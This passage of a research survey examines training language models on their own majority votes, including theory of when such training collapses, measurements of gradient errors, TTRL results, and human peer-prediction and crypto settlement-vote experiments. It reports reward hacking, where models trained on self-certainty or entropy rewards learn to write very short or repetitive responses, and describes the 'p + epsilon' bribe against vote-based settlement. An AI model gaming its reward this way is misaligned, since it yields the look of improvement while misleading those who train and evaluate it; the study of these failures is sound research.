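Here $c$ is the lowest probability the model assigns to its most likely response on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between its two most likely responses. The term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, but a poor starting model also enlarges the term with $1/c$, which does not shrink. The rounds that define $c$ include the starting model, so $1/c$ is at least $\kappa_0$. Fu and colleagues are therefore too generous when they interpret the exponential decay as the fading influence of a poor starting model.

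A more basic limit is that these theorems define the "optimal response" as the one to which the model itself assigns the highest probability. They bound only the model's confidence, so a model that was certain of a wrong answer to every prompt would satisfy the guarantee. The theorems also do not cover models that grade their answers in writing, since a written grade may not follow the model's log-probability.

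### Many questions that share parameters

The theorems so far treat each question separately, but training on one question affects others. He and colleagues trained a model separately on six questions for which its top-scoring attempt was mostly wrong, and the model began to correctly answer two other questions that it had been getting wrong. The effect can also be harmful. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers 0 to every mathematics problem. Sharpening would leave each question with its own answer, so it cannot explain this outcome, or why He and colleagues saw collapse with 512 or more training questions but not with 128 or fewer.

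Ding starts from a question with two possible answers, + and −. Let $p$ be the probability of + and $z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ its logit, which is the number that training adjusts. The model makes three attempts, and each attempt that agrees with the majority earns 1. A rewarded + raises $z$ in proportion to $1-p$, and a rewarded − lowers it in proportion to $p$. Averaged over the three attempts, the possible votes have these effects:

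| Attempts | Probability | Change in $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| + + + | $p^3$ | $1-p$ |
| + + − | $3p^2(1-p)$ | $\tfrac23(1-p)$ |
| + − − | $3p(1-p)^2$ | $-\tfrac23\,p$ |
| − − − | $(1-p)^3$ | $-p$ |

Multiplying each change by its probability and adding them up gives the average change, or drift. The two split votes cancel, which leaves

$$F=p^3(1-p)-p(1-p)^3=p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

The drift always moves the model toward its currently most likely answer, and it shrinks as the model becomes certain. GRPO gives unanimous votes no weight, so its drift comes entirely from split votes, but the formula is the same multiplied by $\sqrt2$.

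Ding connects the questions by writing the logit of question $i$ as $z_i=u_i+\lambda v$, where $u_i$ is specific to that question, $v is shared by all of them, and $\lambda$ is the strength of $v$'s effect. In a language model, $v$ could be a preference for short answers, a particular format or a particular number.

Suppose half the questions lean towards + and half towards −, equally strongly. Their pulls on $v$ cancel until sampling noise nudges every question slightly towards +. If the leading answers have a probability of 62% and the nudge adds 0.1 to every logit, the + questions pull $v$ up with strength 0.067 and the − questions pull it down with strength 0.047, so the nudge grows. If the leading answers have a probability of 90%, the upward pull is 0.068 and the downward pull is 0.076, so the nudge dies away. The switch from growth to decay happens at 79%, where the drift peaks at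 $F^*\approx0.096$.

The outcome is a race. Each question gets only its own share of the updates, one in $N$, while $v$ moves with every update. The more questions there are, the longer each stays undecided, and the longer the nudge has to grow. Let $a$ be the logit of the leading answers, $w$ the size of the nudge and $\eta$ the step size. Then

$$\frac{da}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(a),\qquad \frac{dw}{dt}=\eta\lambda^2F'(a)\,w.$$

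Dividing one equation by the other removes time. By the point where the questions reach 79%, the nudge has grown by a factor of $e^{\Lambda}$, with $\Lambda=\lambda^2N\ln[F^*/F(a)]$. If it began at size $\delta$, it becomes large enough to change answers when the number of questions passes about

$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\ln[F^*/F(a)]}.$$

Above that number, the answers to the questions on the losing side switch, and every question gets the same answer. With $\delta=0.01$, $\lambda=0.1$ and $a=0.5$ (leading answers at 62%), the numerator is 4.6 and the denominator is 0.0051, so $N_c$ is about 900.

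In Ding's simulations with those values of $\lambda$ and $a$, the change came at about 536 questions. The formula is more reliable for relative changes in the critical number than for its absolute value, partly because $\delta$ stands for sampling noise whose size nobody sets directly. It predicts that making $\lambda$ eight times larger should divide the critical number by 64, and in simulation the number fell from 5,750 to 60, a factor of 96. Raising the leading answers' initial probability from 54% to 75% raised the critical number from 189 to 8,740. When that probability started well above 79%, no question changed sides, even in runs ten times longer than usual. Larger votes helped moderately. With GRPO, going from 3 attempts to 16 raised the critical number from 548 to 1,557.

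Shared parameters can also protect a model from collapse. When a network generalises, becoming more confident in its answer to one question also makes it more confident in its separate answers to the others. Ding added this effect to the simulations, and once it was strong enough, no run collapsed at any size tested, up to 32,768 questions.

Ding tested the mechanism directly in a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, and the results supported it. The task was to determine whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Ding first trained the network briefly with correct labels, to between 82% and 92% accuracy, and then only on its own majority votes. One version processed the two halves in both orders and subtracted the results, so any push common to all inputs cancelled out. It collapsed in none of 168 runs. When Ding put a strong common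 push back in, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. Ordinary networks, which already have such pushes, collapsed more often with more questions. One of them collapsed in 0 of 6 runs with 16 questions and in all 6 with 512 or more.

Forecasting which networks would collapse was harder. The best forecast from measurements made before training was correct in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been correct in 73%. One network began so confident that, according to the theory, a shared nudge could hardly grow, but it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Forecasting was difficult partly because the coupling between questions changes as a network learns. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the critical number for a real one is unknown.

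### The entropy bonus

If a model collapses because all its answers drift the same way, rewarding variety across questions should help. Ding adds a bonus proportional to the entropy of the answers pooled over a batch, which is highest when + and − are equally common. While the answers are balanced, the bonus does not affect training, so the model can still become more confident in its answer to each question. According to the theory, any bonus weight above one half stops the common drift, however confident the model is. In simulations with up to 8,192 questions, no run with a weight of one half or more collapsed, and accuracy stayed at 78%.

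The Transformer also stopped giving every input the same answer. This collapse occurred in 7 of 8 runs without the bonus and in none of 24 with a bonus weight of one half or more. But accuracy fell from 82% before the vote training to about 50%, which is chance. The network had other shared directions, which favour + on some inputs and − on others and so keep the total balanced. Once the strongest direction was suppressed, the next strongest dominated, and the network's answers became confident but followed a balanced rule unrelated to the sums.

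The multi-task correction for paying human raters has the same weakness, since it still pays raters who all grade by length. The bonus is also poorly suited to tasks where one answer really is much more common. Counting repeated answers to detect collapse would miss a model that has settled on an irrelevant but balanced rule.

### Errors that cancel across a batch

Wilson and colleagues found that a wrong majority vote hardly pushes its own question towards the wrong answer. Training adds up the gradients, or parameter changes computed from each question, over a whole batch and makes a single update. On two Qwen3 models with 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own gradient accounted for between 0.09% and 0.38% of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first batch for the 4-billion-parameter model, they examined 76 questions whose majority answer was wrong. By a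 first-order estimate, the combined update still raised the expected share of right answers on 82% of them.

Whether the combined update is any good depends on how the errors add up. It can be split into two parts:

$$G_{\text{vote}}=(1-s)\,G_{\text{key}}+E.$$

$G_{\text{key}}$ is the update that an answer key would have produced from the same attempts. The number $s$, the shrinkage, acts much like a smaller step size. The vector $E$, the misdirection, is the part of the update at right angles to $G_{\text{key}}$, and only this part changes the update's direction.

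The useful gradients from different questions partly share a direction, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of questions. The sum of errors that point in unrelated directions grows only with the square root of that number. Going from 16 questions to 256 multiplies a fully shared gradient component by 16 and unrelated errors by 4. In the three models where Wilson and colleagues measured this, the shared part of the useful gradients became larger than the question-specific part at between 37 and 66 questions. If the errors also share a direction, they grow as fast as the useful part, and no batch is large enough to remove them.

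In the simplest case, each mark in the answer key flips independently with probability $\varepsilon$. The expected update is then $(1-2\varepsilon)\,G_{\text{key}}$, where $G_{\text{key}}$ is the expected update with an error-free key. If 30% of marks flip on average, the expected update has the right direction but only 40% of its proper size.

To measure this in real models, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every attempt by five open Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. This let them apply any reward to the same attempts afterwards. They compared updates by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Because the choice of questions adds noise, even two answer-key updates from different halves of the questions had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84, depending on the model. The vote's update on one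 half matched the key's update on the other about as well, at 0.36 to 0.83. After correcting for this noise, they estimated the cosine between the vote's and the key's updates at 0.997 to 1.013 across the five models. (Sampling error can push an estimate above 1.) The least certain estimate had a 95% interval from 0.92 to 1.07, so the two updates could still differ modestly in direction on that model.

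On the smallest model, they then flipped marks in the answer key, either at random or by the length rule described earlier. The corrected cosines with the true update were:

| Marks flipped | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Flipping 30% of rewards by response length turned the update entirely away from the right direction. By comparison, the majority vote gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of attempts on this model, and its errors were no more similar across questions than those of a random reward. A separate reward model, trained to score responses, came out at 0.982, close to 1 but measurably below it, because such a model gives higher scores to certain kinds of response on every question.

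Training also works less well when the votes are fixed before it starts. After 20 training steps, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the model's attempts with the majority answers it gave before training. These old answers were right almost as often as the current ones, on 33% of questions against 35%, but they produced only 63% of the useful part of the update, compared with 98% for current votes.

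These comparisons all concern the next update, but a training run consists of many. The same team trained the 4-billion-parameter model twice on identical questions, once with votes and once with ground truth. After 20 steps, accuracy on a single attempt at 500 held-out mathematics problems had risen by 24 percentage points with votes and 26 with ground truth. Majority-vote accuracy over 64 attempts had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes, and to 84.5% with ground truth. Vote training had mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting, which is what sharpening predicts. It also corrected some wrong majorities. Of 66 hard held-out problems that the original model's majority got wrong, 13 (20%) had a right majority after 20 steps, whereas chance variation between samples would have changed about 7%.

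### Scattered errors and shared errors

Differences in how long training runs and what the questions have in common can reconcile these results. In a large and varied batch, the model's answer to each question changes mostly through training on the others, so a wrong majority vote on that question has little effect. If training keeps returning to the same questions, their separate errors have time to accumulate, and the model's answer to each question moves towards the original majority answer. When the questions are few, this need not harm the rest of the model. He et al. trained repeatedly on 32 questions whose original majority answers were almost all wrong, and accuracy on other problems still rose. They suspect that training on so small a set makes the model certain of its answers to those questions but hardly changes its general behaviour.

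Errors with a common cause can do harm even when no question is repeated. For example, overlooking the second 5 in numbers such as 25 and 50 gives 100! 20 final zeros instead of 24. In a batch of assorted problems, that is one error among hundreds. In a batch about final zeros, the same oversight would give 10 for 50! instead of 12, and 40 for 200! instead of 49. Those errors all teach the same wrong method, and a larger batch of similar questions would reinforce it. A mistake that different models share, by contrast, may still be confined to one question.

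The scattered errors that Wilson and colleagues measured do not necessarily contradict the shared drift in Ding's theory. That drift begins as sampling noise and grows exponentially, so measurements early in training could easily miss it. Wilson and colleagues did find slight accumulation. Between steps 3 and 11, the errors of different updates had an average cosine of 0.03, against 0.40 for the answer-key gradients, and their sum grew slightly faster than the sum of unrelated errors would. This could be the start of a shared drift or a harmless effect that stays small. The training runs in Wilson and colleagues' study lasted only 26 steps, and neither paper followed the errors through a collapse in a language model.

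Checking whether errors are scattered also requires an answer key, because an error is a difference from the update the key would give. The measurements above used between 151 and 636 questions per model. A developer with a few hundred checked answers could repeat these measurements before training on a much larger unchecked set, provided the checked questions resemble the rest. For a task with no checked answers, the developer has to assume the errors are scattered.

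## People paid to agree: laboratory experiments and settlement votes

Experiments can show which equilibrium people reach when a payment rule has several. In the most discouraging experiment, *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014), people paid by peer prediction soon learned to coordinate on uninformative answers, while most people on a fixed payment told the truth. Self-resolving markets and related schemes have done better in the laboratory, probably because the participants had less opportunity to coordinate. Outside the laboratory, cryptocurrency holders vote to settle disputed bets worth millions of dollars and earn rewards for siding with the majority.

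### A game that people learned to coordinate

Gao and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and told them a Halloween story. A group of children visits a house that is equally likely to be type A or type B, and each child secretly receives either M&M's or gummy bears. The chance of receiving M&M's is 20% at a type A house and 70% at a type B house. A clown then asks all the children what they received and sets their pay by comparing their claims. The instructions made clear that players could claim either sweet and that the clown could not check.

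Players stayed with the same two or three partners for 20 or 30 rounds. They could not send messages, but after each round they saw a summary of what the others had claimed. Each player received a fixed $1 plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50. 1,988 people played 861 games, and the analysis excluded 37 games in which someone had lost their connection.

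The payment rules followed the 2009 design by Jurca and Faltings. Under the first rule, the computer compared each player's claim with that of another randomly chosen player. If both said "M&M's", the player earned $1.50, and if both said "gummy bears", $1.20. If the claims differed, the player earned $0.10 for saying "M&M's" or $0.30 for saying "gummy bears". Honesty is an equilibrium because a player who receives one kind of sweet should expect the others to have the same kind. Honest players would average $0.91 a round, but players who all said "M&M's" every time would get $1.50.

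The second rule paid $1.50 for any match and $0.10 otherwise, so that neither unanimous answer would stand out. The other two rules used groups of four and compared each player's claim with the other three. One made unanimity unstable, because players who all agreed got $0.80 each and anyone who switched alone got $0.90. The other left unanimity stable but paid only $0.15 for it. A fifth set of participants played alone for a fixed $0.90 a round.

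A single claim does not reveal a player's strategy, since someone who always says "M&M's" looks honest whenever she receives M&M's. Gao and colleagues therefore fitted a hidden Markov model, in which each player has an unobserved strategy that may change between rounds. A strategy consists of two probabilities, that of saying "M&M's" after receiving M&M's and that of saying it after receiving gummy bears, so perfect honesty is (1, 0). The model estimated four strategies for each payment rule from the data alone. Under the first rule, one was (0.99, 0.04), which is nearly honest, and another was (1.00, 0.99), which means almost always saying "M&M's" whichever sweet the player received. A simpler method, based on finding the round after which every player's claims fitted an equilibrium, gave almost identical results.

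| Payment rule | Payment if all give the same answer | Average payment if all are honest | Games that reached an uninformative equilibrium | Games that reached the honest one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "M&M's" pays most | $1.50 or $1.20 | $0.91 | About 46%, on "M&M's" | 5% or less |
| Both answers pay the same | $1.50 | $0.98 | 36%, on "gummy bears" | Under 4% |
| Unanimity unstable | $0.80 | $0.90 | 11% by answering at random, under 5% with one fixed dissenter | None |
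| Unanimity pays little | $0.15 | $0.50 | Under 2% | None |

Under the first rule, a third of the players said "M&M's" throughout and another third switched to it during the game. Making the two answers pay the same raised honesty only at the start, when 32% of players were honest, twice as many as under the first rule. Nearly all of those who changed strategy moved to "gummy bears". Gummy bears were slightly more common, at 55% of sweets, and players said afterwards that they had noticed this and used it to coordinate.

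Making unanimity unstable or unprofitable prevented it, but did not produce honest play in any of those games. Under the third rule, more than half of the players used a strategy close to guessing, perhaps because they could not work out what the payment table rewarded. Under the fourth rule, players could still profit by ignoring the sweets. If three players said "M&M's" and one said "gummy bears", the three got $1.50 each and the dissenter got $0.10, for an average of $1.15. This is not an equilibrium, because the dissenter would gain five cents by joining the others, though everyone would then get only $0.15. But these payoffs may explain why 26% of players ended up always saying "M&M's", and why players averaged $0.57 when honesty would have paid them $0.50.

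Two-thirds of the people on a fixed payment were honest in every round, compared with between 15% and 20% under the first, third and fourth rules. The comparison is imperfect because the people on a fixed payment also played alone and never saw anyone else's claims, and because Gao and colleagues ran the five versions one after another instead of assigning people to them at random. Still, under the first rule, the share of games in which everyone always said "M&M's" rose from 8% to 46% as the same people kept playing, which is hard to explain without the payments.

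### When honest answers take effort

Lehmann points out that honesty took these players no effort, because they only had to report the sweet on their screen. That favours the fixed payment, which gives people no reason to do any work before they answer. *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) reports an experiment in which people could either complete a laborious task to obtain a private signal or guess. Under peer betting, someone who answers "yes" receives an amount proportional to the share of "yes" answers minus the share expected beforehand, and someone who answers "no" receives the negative of that amount. If the scale is $10, the expected share is 50% and the actual share is 60%, each "yes" earns $1 and each "no" loses $1.

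Paying for accuracy raised the share of people who did the task by about 23 percentage points compared with a flat fee. Peer betting achieved nearly two-thirds of that increase without using the correct answers. In a second study, a health survey during the COVID-19 pandemic, peer betting led more people to admit to situations that broke the guidelines. Nobody could check those answers, so the study shows only that they shifted in the direction the researchers expected from more honest answers.

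The rule cancels all bets when the answers are unanimous, but people who could talk to each other could still exploit it. If 99 out of 100 said "yes" in the example, each of them would earn $4.90 and the dissenter would lose $4.90. As in the fourth Halloween game, a group needs only one dissenter to avoid the penalty on unanimity, and it could compensate that person from its winnings.

Lehmann's review found that most experiments on the Bayesian truth serum did not really test the payment rule, though their results also seem encouraging. Researchers usually told participants that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining how the scoring worked. This announcement does change behaviour. In one study by Ray Weaver and Drazen Prelec, people giving away real money donated 44% of their earnings, while people asked a hypothetical question said they would donate 77%. The hypothetical figure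 was 47% among people told that honesty paid, but a fixed payment with the same announcement might have had the same effect. In another of their experiments, participants saw only their scores, without the announcement, and claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the survey went on. This is better evidence for the rule itself, but few experiments have produced evidence of this kind.

### Markets that settle on their own price

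Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, suggest why a self-resolving market might work despite its uninformative equilibria. Traders need to guess what other traders will do, and the question is often the only thing they all have in common. They may therefore simply answer it, expecting everyone else to do the same.

To test this, Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams had six people trade in ten rounds. Each round they randomly assigned three people to an ordinary market and three to a self-resolving one. Both groups estimated the share of black balls in the same virtual urn, and both saw five random draws, one a minute. The ordinary market paid traders for moving the price towards the true share, and the self-resolving market paid them for moving it towards the closing price. Trading stopped at a random moment one to two minutes after the last draw, so traders could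 not safely place a large bet at the last second to set the closing price.

The closing prices of the self-resolving markets had an average squared error of 0.012, compared with 0.033 for the ordinary ones. These correspond to errors of about 11 and 18 percentage points. Nearly all of the difference comes from one round, in which the ordinary market closed at 72% and the true share was 28%. Without that round, the averages are 0.013 and 0.014. The ordinary market was more accurate in six of the ten rounds.

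Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams acknowledge that twenty markets are too few to detect a real difference. The same six people traded in both kinds of market and may have carried habits from one to the other. Two of them could not clearly explain afterwards how the payments differed. The instructions described the closing price as the market's estimate of the chance of drawing a black ball, which may have encouraged traders to treat it that way. A follow-up by Ahlstrom-Vij (2020), also titled *Self-resolving information markets*, again compared pairs of markets that were identical except in how they paid out. Ahlstrom-Vij found that prices in these pairs were more alike than those in randomly matched pairs, and that the two kinds of market were about equally accurate.

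The traders in the 2018 experiment had a motive to coordinate, since pushing the price to an extreme and leaving it there would have paid them well, but they had little means of doing so. Their partners changed every round, they did not know when trading would end, and only the draws pointed them all to the same number. One participant said it was not clear what else to do but bet on the draws and assume others were doing the same. The Halloween players, by contrast, had fixed partners, twenty or more rounds, a record of past claims and only two possible answers. Nobody has tested whether traders in a self-resolving market would stay honest under those conditions, and the 2018 experiment included no one trying to manipulate the price.

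Replication markets operate on a larger scale, but they provide little evidence of what traders would do if they knew from the start that their winnings would depend only on the market price. In these markets, researchers bet on whether a repeat of a published experiment will produce the same result. Across 103 findings, the markets predicted the outcome correctly 73% of the time, but the traders knew that actual replications would determine their winnings. Even if an organiser repeated only some of the studies and paid out the other markets at their final prices, traders who did not know which studies would be repeated would have a reason to bet on the truth in all of them. Lehmann notes that even a small chance of a real check preserves the incentive for honesty under a proper scoring rule.

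### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters for predicting the median forecast of a separate group. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices a few weeks ahead. One group competed for $100 prizes by trying to match the actual outcomes, and another by trying to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people who had been among the most accurate in earlier tournaments. In a control group, a lottery decided who won the prizes.

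The researchers standardised forecasting errors so that lower scores are better. People paid for matching the panel did almost as well as people paid on outcomes, even though they never expected anyone to compare their forecasts with the truth. Their median score was −0.52, compared with −0.53 for people paid on outcomes and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes each person thought possible, payment on outcomes had a small but statistically significant advantage (−0.61 against −0.51).

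However, participants could not influence the panel, and they had good reason to think it knew more than they did. Lehmann argues that this is closer to scoring people against a proxy for the truth than against their peers. Karger and colleagues had also offered the superforecasters prizes for matching the actual outcomes, so the scheme still relied indirectly on ground truth.

In a second study, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters did predict each other's estimates. In the summer of 2020, they estimated how many American COVID-19 deaths each of 13 policies or combinations of policies would prevent. The teams had no contact, yet they ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes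 differed from their beliefs, by an average of 15%.

Agreement between the teams does not show that they were right, and nobody can check forecasts for policies that were never adopted. The forecasts of total deaths without any new policy are easier to check. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the official count was just under 379,000. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but the count was already close to 317,000 by the end of September. Both teams relied on published epidemiological models and news reports, so the same sources could have led them to the same mistakes.

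### Disputed bets and token votes

Polymarket is a prediction market on which people bet cryptocurrency on real events. When users disagree about what happened, holders of UMA, a token issued by a separate project, vote on the outcome, and those with more tokens have more votes. Voters submit sealed answers and reveal them later, which the project says stops them from influencing each other. Besides "yes" and "no", they can answer that the outcome is unknown or that it is too early to tell.

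According to UMA's voting instructions, the majority determines which answer is correct. Voters must first lock up, or "stake", their tokens. Anyone who votes for a losing answer or doesn't vote loses 0.1% of their stake, and the winning voters share the proceeds. An outside audit by OpenZeppelin (2022) describes this as a transfer from minority voters and absentees to the majority. *DVM 2.0*, UMA's description of the system, says the penalty "hardens the schelling point", meaning the answer people choose because they expect others to choose it. This is a form of output agreement in which wealthier participants count for more.

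The penalty for a wrong or missed vote is small: a holder with 10,000 staked tokens loses 10, however much the bettors have at stake. Staking earns about 17% a year, so she could vote on the losing side roughly 160 times in a year before the penalties cancelled those earnings. A holder who has also bet on the disputed question may easily stand to win more from the bet than she could lose from the vote.

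Votes on Polymarket disputes are harder to interpret than experiments that change only the payment rule, because some voters have side bets, a few have far more votes than the rest, and the question may be ambiguous. Any of these could explain a result that looks wrong.

### The Ukraine minerals vote

In March 2025 a vote settled about $7 million of bets on whether, by the end of the month, Ukraine and the United States would sign a deal giving the United States access to Ukraine's rare earth minerals. They had not signed one, but the market paid out on "yes".

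News reports of the vote differ. CoinDesk's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025) reports that an account with about 1.3 million tokens, one of the five largest stakes, voted "yes", and calls this an attack. ForkLog, citing the journalist Colin Wu, reports that a single large holder used three accounts to cast 5 million tokens, 25% of the votes. Both figures could be right if CoinDesk identified only one of the three accounts, but neither report says so.

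UMA's supporters replied that there had been no attack and that the system had worked as intended. *Governance Attack Strikes Polymarket* reports that a social media user instead blamed negligence, saying Polymarket clarified how the question should be read only after voters had submitted their sealed answers. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations and its own clarification, but it refused refunds, saying this was not a "market failure".

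A holder with 25% of the votes needs a third of the remaining votes to win a simple majority. UMA has raised the threshold for settling a dispute from a simple majority to 65%, so the same holder now needs 53% of the remaining votes. A vote that falls short goes to another round. The change makes it harder for one person to force a result, but some voters may follow a large holder because they expect that side to win and want to avoid the penalty. Sealed votes do not prevent this if people discuss the question beforehand. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes anonymous traders arguing over outcomes in an online chatroom.

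The holder's motive is unclear from the amounts involved. CoinDesk found that the largest winner made about $55,000. It also found that 1.3 million tokens would have cost over $2 million and that the account had started buying them more than a year earlier. At that price, voting with the minority would have cost the holder about $2,000. A $55,000 win would have far exceeded that loss, but CoinDesk did not show that the holder had placed a bet.

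### Ambiguous questions

A larger dispute followed in July 2025 over whether Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy had worn a suit before that month. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* puts the market's trading volume at $242 million. The initial result was "yes", but after nine days and several disputes the final outcome was "no". UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that he had seen no evidence of collusion.

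In December 2025 token holders voted on a question about Polymarket. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) explains that traders had bet on whether the company would launch its American platform before the end of the year. In November it had opened the platform to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether that counted as a launch.

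Honest, well-informed voters could disagree about both questions, because the answers depend on what counts as a suit or a launch. A reward for agreeing gives such voters a way to settle on one meaning, but it also lets a token holder who has bet on the outcome argue for the more profitable one. A one-sided vote does not prove that the question was clear or the answer right. In an earlier dispute, according to CoinDesk, nearly all the voting token holders decided that Donald Trump's son Barron was probably not involved in a cryptocurrency called DJT, but Polymarket said they were wrong.

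### The "p + epsilon" bribe

A briber can exploit the reward for agreeing without owning any tokens. UMA's *Known Issues* discusses a form of bribery based on the "p + epsilon" attack, which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had described earlier. Suppose everyone who votes with the majority receives a reward $p$ of $10, and everyone else receives nothing. The briber publicly promises $11 to anyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the false answer loses. The extra dollar is the epsilon. Each voter then faces these payments:

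| | Most others vote for the true answer | Most others vote for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for the true answer | $10 | $0 |
| Vote for the false answer | $11, from the briber | $10 |

Voting for the false answer pays more whatever the others do. If everyone therefore votes for it, the false answer wins and the briber pays nothing. To make the promise believable, the briber must lock up enough money to keep it. With 101 voters, at most 50 can be on the losing side, so a deposit of $550 covers every case. Increasing the reward for agreeing requires a larger deposit, but the briber still gets it all back if the false answer wins. UMA analyses a variant in which the briber pays for every corrupted vote, so the attack costs money even when it succeeds.

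The Ukraine vote suggests how large a bribe might need to be, although none of these reports alleges one. ForkLog's figures imply that holders cast about 20 million tokens. The 0.1% penalty on all of them would be 20,000 tokens, or about $30,000 at the price implied by CoinDesk's estimate, while bettors had staked $7 million. A bribe might have to be somewhat larger than the penalty, because voters on the losing side would also miss their share of other people's penalties.

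Lambur answers fears of manipulation by arguing that token holders want their tokens to gain value, and that tokens in a manipulated system would become worthless. This matters a great deal to a large holder, since a 1% fall in the token's price costs ten times as much as the penalty for a wrong vote. It matters less to a small holder, because her vote will almost never change the result and so will almost never affect the value of her tokens, while the bribe depends on how she votes.

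## Training runs rewarded by the model's own majority vote

When a model trains on its own majority answers, its maths scores often rise as fast as with an answer key, at least for the first few hundred updates. In longer runs on large sets of questions, most models eventually collapse. Restricting the questions or taking the votes from a more stable model delays collapse, but few tests have run long enough to show whether either method prevents it.

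### The training loop

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the questions of a test they were about to take, without the answers. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning. For each question, the loop runs as follows:

1. The model writes 64 solutions, with some randomness in each.
2. A program extracts the final answers, and the most common one becomes the pseudo-label.
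3. The program keeps 32 of the solutions for training and gives each its majority-vote reward.
4. GRPO makes the rewarded solutions more probable.
5. The next time the question comes up, the updated model votes again.

A small test comes up many times. Zuo and colleagues went through the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, 80 times.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues used almost the same loop for ordinary training, with large question sets and separate tests. Each update used 16 questions, with 32 solutions per question. The program excluded solutions without a readable final answer from the vote, and dropped a question if none of its 32 solutions had one. Both versions need answers that a program can compare, so they suit mathematics and multiple-choice questions but not essays.

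### Early gains

Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on each test. These are percentages of correct answers on a single attempt, before and after training:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC (easier contest) | MATH-500 | GPQA (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
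| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The largest AIME gain, 27 points, is about eight more problems out of 30. Scores on GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options, rose only slightly or fell. Several models started not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so their votes carried little information. The method can also fail in mathematics when the model starts out weak. Mistral-Nemo, another open model, went from 0.8% to 0% on AIME, although it gained 10 points on MATH-500.

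The trained models became more accurate than their own earlier majority votes. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8% with a majority vote over 1,024 attempts, while the trained model averaged 68.1% on single attempts, according to He and colleagues. They attribute these scores to AIME 2024, but the trained model's score matches the one Zuo and colleagues give for AMC. Shafayat and colleagues compared majority votes before and after test-time training and found a smaller improvement.

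Some of the gains probably come from learning to present answers properly. *Co-rewarding* reports that Qwen3-8B-Base, before training on majority votes, scored 72.4% on MATH-500 but only 27.8% on GSM8K, a set of much easier school problems. The model almost certainly already had the arithmetic skills GSM8K requires, yet the training raised its GSM8K score to about 90%.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues replaced the correct answers to some training questions with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when 70% of the answers were wrong. Llama models did worse once half were wrong, and so did Qwen on puzzles about graphs, which its earlier training had probably covered less. A higher maths score from a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that its majority votes were correct.

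### From peak to collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. At its best, vote training roughly doubled the untrained model's average score. On either 12,000 problems from the MATH collection or 919 from past AIME contests, vote training matched the best results of training with ground-truth answers.

The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder competition problems. Scores with majority-vote rewards at first rose as fast as with ground truth, peaked after about 400 to 600 updates, around halfway through the first pass over the problems, and then fell sharply. Scores with ground truth kept improving, and the vote-trained model's peak was about 75% of the final score with ground truth. The MATH run also collapsed when it continued for more than two passes, or about 1,500 updates.

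He and colleagues tested whether better settings would prevent this. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards that need no answer key, and tuned each one separately. The rewards failed in different ways:

- **Gradual decline.** Majority voting lasted longest, along with self-certainty, which rewards next-word probabilities that are far from uniform. Neither collapsed within one pass.
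- **Short answers.** One reward was the probability of the whole response, which shrinks with every added token, so the model learned to write very little.
- **Repetition.** Two rewards based on entropy, or uncertainty about the next token, take an average over the response. Length costs nothing under an average, and repeated text is easy to predict, so the model padded its responses with repetition.

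The ranking may not hold elsewhere. Self-certainty was one of the two most stable rewards here, but Rahman and colleagues found that it collapsed in every setting they tried.

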